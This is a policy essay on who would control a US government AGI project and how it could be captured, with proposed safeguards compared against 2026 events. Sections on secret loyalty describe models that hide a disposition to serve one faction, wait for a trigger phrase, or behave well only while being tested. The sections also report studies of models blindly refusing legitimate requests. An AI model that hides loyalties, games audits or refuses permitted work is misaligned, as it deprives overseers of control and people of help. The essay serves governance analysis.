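Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the idea of a government AGI project in June 2024 with his essay *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the government would take charge of the leading AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expected the top companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought every alternative was worse.

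### Who would be in command

Aschenbrenner doubted that start-ups could protect their models from Chinese spies or manage the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He also worried that a company's chief executive might be able to overthrow the government with it, and would not need the employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them by then. Elected governments have courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders, and he argued that these checks have held up for hundreds of years.

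He did not say which official should command the project. He compared the arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which do military work under contract, and suggested in a footnote that the Senate should confirm the key officials. He also admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would work. This is a serious gap because his case for the government relies partly on people refusing illegal orders. If automation lets a chief executive do without employees, it also lets a president or an agency chief do without the people who might refuse.

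In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a government program like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs, for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve members approved. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order ahead of other customers' orders.

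The commission did not name an agency or official to run the program. One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, he acknowledged the risks but said he would take American democracy over the Chinese government any day. His preference between the two countries is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who within the American government should control AGI.

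If the details were left to the executive branch, the president would in practice decide them. Unless Congress required otherwise, he could place the project inside an existing department under someone the Senate had never confirmed. Some later writers gave these details more attention. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has separate chapters on the chain of command and on who would own the project.

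*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, found that most of his political forecasts had not come true by May 2026, although most of the technical ones it examined were holding up. The companies had not merged, and Congress had not provided trillions of dollars. The government had also not created the project through the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. Some of his forecasts have deadlines in 2027 and 2028, so it is too early to call them wrong.

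### Calls for and against nationalization

By 2026 some writers wanted the government to own the AI companies outright. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called the technology a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) proposed using the Defense Production Act to take the companies without paying for them. The Constitution's requirement of just compensation would be an obstacle. A larger difficulty is that the act gives its powers to the president, while Ackerman wants the public in control and distrusts AI's growing role in the security agencies.

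Adam Thierer argued the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth, and that AI is only the latest example. The dispute does not follow party lines. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Mike Masnick accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists.

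### Federal pressure on AI companies

The government can influence what an AI company builds and who can use it without owning the company. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred the use of its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that wording. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion on the dispute.

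A good democratic argument for Hegseth's position is that nobody elected Anthropic, and the country would not let a general choose which lawful operations to support. But "any lawful use" makes the law the only limit, and the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, what the law allows. As an outsider, Anthropic could refuse, and Hegseth could not fire Amodei as he had fired generals, though he could take away the company's business.

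Two federal courts reached different conclusions about parallel actions against Anthropic. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing it, and had no real basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2 to 1 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

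Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

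On June 5 President Trump set a general policy on the issue in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or substantially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, as far as the law permits, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. They must also bring in advanced models from several suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations linked the ban on "kill switches" to the dispute with Anthropic and described the use of several suppliers as a hedge against depending on one.

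No commander would want a weapon that its manufacturer could switch off during a war. But the policy also means a supplier can't withdraw its model without an agency's consent, even after discovering that the agency is abusing the model.

A week later the administration used a more powerful tool. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had major new hacking abilities. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to get approval before any foreign national, including those living in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It took the models offline.

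Export laws normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply them to people who merely use a model. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. In late June the government allowed selected organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Both models returned on July 1.

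The order against Anthropic also changed how other companies saw a supposedly voluntary program. On June 2 Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners receive them. Trump specified in the order that it created no licensing requirement. But on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad release in July.

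Two think tanks with different politics concluded that this was effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made the argument in June, and Adam Conner developed it in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but kept it secret. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

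Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He was more worried about unpublished rules, which he wrote could hypothetically let officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats without anyone finding out.

### Replacing the head and narrowing access

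Someone could capture an agency-run AGI project by taking four steps, in any order: replacing its head, giving fewer people access to its best systems, changing what those systems do, and removing the people who would object. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, helps explain why these steps could be more dangerous than similar ones at an ordinary agency. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and identifies exclusive access, singular loyalty and secret loyalty as risk factors.

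A president could probably take the first step lawfully, by dismissing the project's head at will and installing an acting head with as little relevant experience as Bill Pulte had. The president could probably replace the heads of the offices that run the testing framework in the same way. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the NSA leads the work on testing models and arranging early access to them, together with the national cyber director and others. Trump has already replaced the NSA's director and the national cyber director, though neither removal is known to have been related to testing AI models.

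An agency chief who wanted to capture the project could skip this step because they would already be in charge. They would mainly need to avoid being dismissed.

The next step leads to exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. An AGI project would have good reasons to restrict access, since China would try to steal its models and careless users could do great harm. Each restriction could therefore look like ordinary security. But the few people who kept access could use the AI to plan, hack and persuade, while courts, Congress and rival agencies would have no comparable AI to help them detect or resist this.

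Forethought expects rising costs and government centralization to concentrate access even without a plot. A leading project could also pull further ahead once its AI began to improve itself. Exclusive access would give a president advice that no rival had. It could also help an agency chief keep the job, as secret files did for J. Edgar Hoover, because a president who could not use or understand the system without the chief's help would be afraid to fire the chief.

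### Changing whom the systems obey

Singular loyalty means officials openly make AI systems obey one leader rather than the law or an institution. If AI systems replace the people who might refuse an order, a leader could get obedience by deciding how developers train the systems.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't expect this to happen by default, because the public would want government AI to follow the law. They imagine more gradual routes. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a foreign rival quickly deploys AI-controlled robots. The developers have trained the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority if they conflict. In another, a popular president demands that government AI put his directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal.

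Trump's June memorandum addresses part of this problem. He told agencies to use AI in accordance with the law, banned its use for unlawful surveillance or censorship, and defined the chain of command as one that serves "a lawful objective". But he also wanted steerability, which he defined as the ability to shape a system's behavior to pursue "a given set of objectives". An official who can choose those objectives has great power, and the public memorandum does not explain what a system should do if a superior orders it to break the law. It also creates no right enforceable against the government in court.

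An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve one person or group and hides this. Such a system would appear to follow its official rules until it had a chance to help that person or group. Researchers have already built demonstration models that conceal their goals in this way. A secret loyalty could also spread to later systems, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Testers might miss it, especially if the project's technology were far ahead of theirs.

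A president can demand singular loyalty openly and describe it as respect for the chain of command, but would need help from people with the skills and access to train the models to obtain secret loyalty. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalty, partly because they could use obedient AI systems to do the work without telling anyone else. A government that protected its project from an ambitious president might therefore still be at risk from the project's leader.

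### Removing the people who would object

The remaining step is to remove people who might object, though this might matter less than automation. Suppose an unlawful plan needs 200 people to cooperate, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 2 percent (0.98^200). If AI does most of the work and the plan needs only 5 people, that chance rises to about 90 percent.

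In general, if the plan needs n people and each refuses with probability p, the chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| People needed | Chance that each refuses | Average number of refusals | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2% | 4 | 2% |
| 200, after a purge | 0.5% | 1 | 37% |
| 50 | 2% | 1 | 36% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 5, after a purge | 0.5% | 0.025 | 98% |

When the refusal rate p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the average number of refusals. Reducing the number of people needed from 200 to 50 therefore helps the leader about as much as a purge that cuts the refusal rate by three-quarters. The leader also needs no excuse to fire anyone, because replacing staff with AI can be an ordinary way to save money.

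But people rarely decide independently. They read the same legal memo, hear the same rumors and watch what their colleagues do. Suppose that half the time the order comes with such convincing legal approval that nobody refuses, and the other half each person has a 4 percent chance of refusing. Each person's average chance of refusing is still 2 percent, but the chance that none of 200 people refuses rises from about 2 percent to about 50 percent. A large staff is a much weaker safeguard if everyone relies on the same lawyer, so a leader has a strong reason to replace that lawyer first.

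The same dependence can help people resist once someone objects, as when Justice Department officials agreed to resign together in January 2021. The calculation also treats all refusals alike. A leader can often replace someone who only refuses, as Nixon did in the Saturday Night Massacre, but one person who goes to the press might stop a plan.

Copies of an AI model will tend to react to an order in the same way, so a thousand copies may provide little more protection against an unlawful order than one. If developers have successfully trained the model to refuse such orders, it could be more reliable than a frightened official, but if they have trained it to obey one leader, every copy may comply.

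### Why capture might fail

A plot to take over the country's most important AI project could stay secret for a long time, even though secret abuses often come out and this one would be a major news story. The FBI ran COINTELPRO for 15 years before burglars exposed it, and *Situational Awareness* points out that even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner expected AGI researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Those measures would help keep out Chinese spies, but they would also make it harder for an honest researcher to warn Congress or resign.

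Rivalry between agencies could also make capture harder. Hoover helped to stop the Huston Plan partly because it threatened the FBI's territory. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies will use models from several companies and may also develop their own, so one captured project would not automatically control everyone's AI. But the memorandum also directs agencies to share data and models across security networks, and a single national project would centralize AI much more. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger is significantly higher with only one leading project, and they recommend avoiding centralization unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Aschenbrenner would reply that one project is easier to defend from spies and would not have to race against other American companies.

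Courts and Congress can also intervene, and Judge Lin's ruling shows that a company can win against the security agencies. But courts can be much slower than the agencies. Anthropic had 90 minutes to obey the export-control order, while the appeals court ruled more than six months after Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. Anthropic also knew what the government had done to it and could afford to sue, whereas people who lose access to a classified system may not know why, or what others are doing with it.

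Congress has reacted even more slowly. By the time of Conner's article for the Center for American Progress, several senators had written to the administration about the secret framework, and members had introduced the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Congress would have more influence over a new project if the project really needed trillions of dollars. The administration needed no such budget for its 2026 actions because it relied on contracts and existing export laws.

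Finally, a purge could ruin the project by driving away its best people. The loyalty-competence trade-off would be especially severe for a core team of a few hundred researchers, whom other companies or countries would be eager to hire. The risk of losing them may be the strongest deterrent to a purge while the project still depends on human researchers. That deterrent would weaken as AI took over their work, so a leader who waited until AGI existed could remove them with much less damage to the project.

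## Safeguards for a government AGI project, tested against the record

A leader who plans to purge an AGI project may wait until AI can replace its researchers, so any safeguard that depends on those researchers has to work before then. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes safeguards for a project under direct government control. They mainly address accidents, such as losing control of a powerful system, and the paper treats the concentration of power as a separate subject. But a president or project chief who wanted to capture the project would first face the same safeguards.

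### A board with binding authority

In this design, Congress creates a civilian board of technical experts, and the project needs the board's approval at four points: before a model's main training run, after it, before anyone in the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, staff present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and they can continue only if a supermajority of the board agrees.

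Hastings-Woodhouse based the board partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted the AGI board to have binding authority, more like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

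After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the members of such a board from removal at will. It could add a separate watchdog that works for Congress, but the watchdog could only report on the project.

Quorum and supermajority rules would offer more protection if the law also barred acting members. Firing the members who object would then leave the board unable to approve anything until the Senate confirmed replacements.

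These rules have a large gap, because Hastings-Woodhouse deliberately kept the board out of decisions about strategic uses of AI. A president could have an approved model search for leakers or plan a campaign against political opponents without another board vote. Congress could close part of the gap by requiring the board to approve each type of use. It could also require a court order for uses against Americans, as it did for national security wiretaps in 1978. But the Carter Page warrants show how much court review depends on honest applications.

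The law would also have to specify what happens when the board can't meet. Under the design, the board decides whether to resume training after an emergency pause. If training could restart without the board's vote, firing its members would be a way to end the pause.

An empty board would stall the whole project, and a president could blame the Senate for letting China catch up. Congress can sometimes withstand this kind of pressure, as it did when it let Section 702 expire in June 2026 rather than renew it under Bill Pulte. The threat of falling behind in a race for AGI would be harder to withstand.

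### Dissent, watchdogs and emergency pauses

Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel is modeled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, review a technical objection. A surrogate can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Fear of retaliation has often kept staff from using such channels, and it is unclear whether whistleblower law protects staff who use them.

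A researcher who raised a technical point would find it hard to stay anonymous in a team of a few hundred, where colleagues can guess who it was. The researcher could then lose their security clearance, as one of the CIA's top Russia experts did in August 2025 when Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard revoked 37 clearances. A complaint about retaliation would go to an inspector general.

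Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one who monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. The 2025 firings suggest this official's job would be insecure, so Congress could also let staff take complaints directly to the Government Accountability Office. That office works for Congress and reviewed the government's COVID-19 vaccine program in 2021. It could not stop the project, but it would be much harder for the president to silence than an inspector general.

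The design also lets any member of the technical staff halt a training run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. One designated contact carries out each request, so a new chief would have an obvious reason to put a loyalist in that post. Rotating the post among senior staff, as Hastings-Woodhouse suggests, would help a little.

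A pause stops training but not the use of existing models, so it would be most useful against capture as a warning. Auditors, risk monitors and the board would learn of the pause within hours. Justice Department officials stopped Jeffrey Clark's appointment in January 2021 partly because they learned of it in time to organize. The warning would become less reliable as AI took over the training work and fewer people were there to notice a problem.

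Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a detailed plan for responding to an "internal coup", in which people inside the project try to use its AI to seize power. The response might include an emergency shutdown or military intervention. This could work against a rogue project chief, because the president could order either measure. It offers little protection if the president, who commands the armed forces, is part of the plot.

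### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Another approach is to build the refusal into the AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that an aspiring dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse partly because they fear prison. AI doesn't fear prison. If developers trained it only for loyalty, it would be what the paper calls an "AI henchman", obeying the law only when a violation might get its boss into trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break core laws, including constitutional and criminal law.

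Suing the government afterward would be a weak substitute. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if an AI ran the prison, because the relevant civil rights law covers only persons and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agencies to prove that an AI agent follows the law before using it in sensitive work. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress make this a condition of funding. *Slaughter* does not affect Congress's power to set that condition, because the power concerns spending, not removal.

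The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. A president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI that sometimes rejects these interpretations. If Congress couldn't, a president could replace the head of that office, get a new interpretation, and have every copy of the AI accept it. AI could instead predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court.

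Even perfect obedience to the law would not prevent every abuse. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, agencies can already buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and AI could use it to track millions of people at once.

### What current models do

AI developers already publish rules on helping people gain power. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, quotes Anthropic's instruction that its model Claude refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes "red-line" principles based on human safety and human rights, but OpenAI is wary of going much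 further. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training a model to choose which instructions to obey, based on its own view of what is good for society, would make the company a judge of morality.

Models follow such rules unevenly. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Hall, March 2026) tested five leading models on 138 scenarios, including one about identifying protest organizers with facial recognition. Claude and ChatGPT resisted every direct request, while Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But when asked for routine changes to software whose authoritarian purpose was obvious from the code, all five models helped almost every time. Developers have released newer models since then. Human agencies have long had the same weakness. In 1971, the CIA equipped Howard Hunt because each request looked small.

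*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, October 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models. When users asked for help taking power from someone else, the models refused 23.6 percent of the time on average. The rate rose from 13.8 percent when one individual would lose power to 41.3 percent when a whole society would, so the models usually helped even then. An ideal model would not refuse every request, since taking power from someone can be as ordinary as winning a competitor's license. The study also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have affected the results.

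More refusals would not necessarily make a project safer. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) found that models refused 75.4 percent of requests to get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. In more than half of all cases, the models recognized the problem with the rule but refused anyway. In a captured project, the AI might therefore refuse to help an honest researcher get a warning past the new chief's secrecy rules.

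Refusals can also match a government's political priorities. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with identical political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China, and they also resisted helping people organize, even for peaceful pro-government rallies. The study could not establish that Chinese regulation caused this. In *An Export We Don't Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism about countries that punish it, compared with 14 percent for freer countries.

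### Who could rewrite the rules

A new project chief could change a model's behavior quickly by editing its standing instructions or the software around it. Retraining the model takes more skill and computing power, but it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Liu and colleagues note that restrictions in the weights are copied along with the model.

Company rules provide little protection against such changes. The blogger thezvi points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not explain who can amend the constitution or who must approve an amendment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rewrote the company's principles in April 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The new version opposes concentrating power in a few companies, but a later version could drop that position. OpenAI has also promised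 never to use hidden instructions to make its own products, such as ChatGPT, less objective. As worded, the promise does not cover a version that an agency runs for itself.

A new acting head of a government project could order new instructions for the model within a day of taking over. The best protection would be to treat any change to the model's core rules as another checkpoint that needs a supermajority of the board. The project would also have to repeat the law-following test after each change and send the results to Congress's watchdog, because a test done only before first use would not show how the model behaves after a new chief retrains it.

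### Audits, shared access and several suppliers

Auditors can look for a secret loyalty by sending a model the same request twice with the names swapped. Martorell and colleagues did this with nationalities and found that both American and Chinese models were more likely to help weaken a target from the United States or an allied country than one from China or its allies. Refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points, so the method can detect small biases. An auditor could run the same test with the president's name and a rival's.

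This would not find a loyalty that stays hidden until someone types a secret phrase, which is one of O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's worries. Models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave well until it is over. Auditors would therefore need the training data, the weights and a record of who changed the model. All would be highly classified, so a president could end an audit by revoking the auditors' clearances. Two audit teams, one working for Congress, would be harder to stop.

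*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies control who can use their most advanced internal systems. It suggests several levels of access, possibly based on security clearances, with a board and a technical team to monitor use. It also recommends that companies share information about the systems with cleared staff and government agencies. It notes that many of the same concerns would remain if the government took over the companies.

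Requiring clearances to use an agency's AI could make exclusive access easier, because whoever controls the clearances decides who can use the AI. Logs of the AI's use would help only if the agency's chief couldn't delete them and someone the chief can't fire could read them. Giving courts, Congress and other agencies their own models of nearly equal ability to check the project's work would help more, but it would also give foreign spies more places to steal from.

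In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to use several AI suppliers. Using several suppliers helps protect agencies against a hidden flaw or secret loyalty in one company's model. It gives the public less protection against the government, because the government can drop a supplier that refuses its terms and keep the others, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

### One project or several?

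*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single AGI project with several. Hadshar and Davidson were very uncertain overall, but guessed that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power. It would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. It would also probably work more closely with the White House than each of several projects would, because a president has limited time.

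They accept that Congress could design checks for a single project, but they worry that leaders could reverse these checks once the project had become powerful, because the checks would be policy choices. Companies that compete for customers, by contrast, have a commercial reason to keep offering their best systems, whatever the current policy is.

One of the main arguments for a single project is that competing companies may neglect safety to get ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful company would overtake it. Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could limit this race, and that companies also compete to look responsible. They also doubt that a single project would slow the race with China. Pooling American computing power might create a lead large enough to allow a pause, but China might speed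 up in response.

A single project might also be easier to secure, because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would attract more serious attacks, and Hadshar and Davidson think the government could help secure several companies instead. They admit that they are not security experts and that they consider a disaster from uncontrolled AI less likely than many others do. Someone who disagreed with them about both security and the likelihood of such a disaster could reasonably prefer one project despite the danger of capture.

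They also suggest compromises. A government project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, a central body could approve large training runs at several companies, and the leading company could be required to sell its rivals a model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

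Events since 2024 have somewhat weakened the case for having several companies develop AGI, because the government has shown how much pressure it can put on each of them. But Anthropic could still publicly refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue. A division of a government agency could have done neither, and its head could have been fired the same day.

A company's chief might also capture its AI by narrowing access, replacing objectors and retraining the model, as an agency chief could. Hall notes that tests of the public version would not reveal that a lab's leader could change the model at will. Stix and colleagues expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first and perhaps never release some of them, so outsiders might not know which systems the chief had. A president can't fire a company chief, which protects an honest one from political pressure but makes a corrupt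 one harder to remove. Rival companies and mandatory outside audits would be the main checks, and both would weaken if one company got far ahead.

A coalition of democracies could give part of the control over an AGI project to people no US president could remove. Suppose five governments ran a project together and three had to approve each major training run. An American president could dismiss the American members of its board but not the British or Japanese ones.

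The host country would be the weak point, since its leader could seize the data centers. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses chips that work only with a valid license, an idea the RAND Corporation has studied for export controls. If the partners held some of the licenses, seized chips would stop working when those licenses expired. Such chips could take years to develop, though. A coalition would also make decisions more slowly and give spies more people to recruit. The coalition might start with technology for checking that countries obey limits on AI, which is less sensitive than the AI itself. In 1988 even the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tried out methods for monitoring each other's nuclear tests.

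### Where each safeguard is weakest

| Safeguard | Threat it meets | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| Board with quorum and supermajority rules | A president or chief who expands the project without outside consent | It may not cover new uses of approved models |
| Dissent channel | A chief who hides dangers or abuses | Leaders can guess who complained and revoke their clearance |
| Special inspector general | Misconduct inside the project | The president can fire the inspector, and courts may not reverse it |
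| Watchdog working for Congress | Abuses by either the president or the chief | It can't order a halt and needs access to secrets |
| Staff power to pause training | Dangerous or secret training runs | It doesn't stop the use of existing models |
| Plan for an internal coup | A rogue project chief | The president controls the response |
| Law-following AI | Unlawful orders and singular loyalty | Executive branch lawyers may decide what is lawful, and a new chief can retrain the model |
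| Loyalty audits | Secret loyalty | Auditors may miss a hidden trigger or lose their clearances |
| Logged and shared access | Exclusive access | A chief may control the logs, and sharing makes theft easier |
| Several suppliers | A hidden flaw or loyalty in one company's model | The government can drop companies that refuse its terms |
| Several companies under oversight | Capture of the only leading project | One company may get far ahead under a chief whom outsiders can't remove |
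| Coalition of democracies | One president's power to fire everyone in charge | The host country can seize the data centers |
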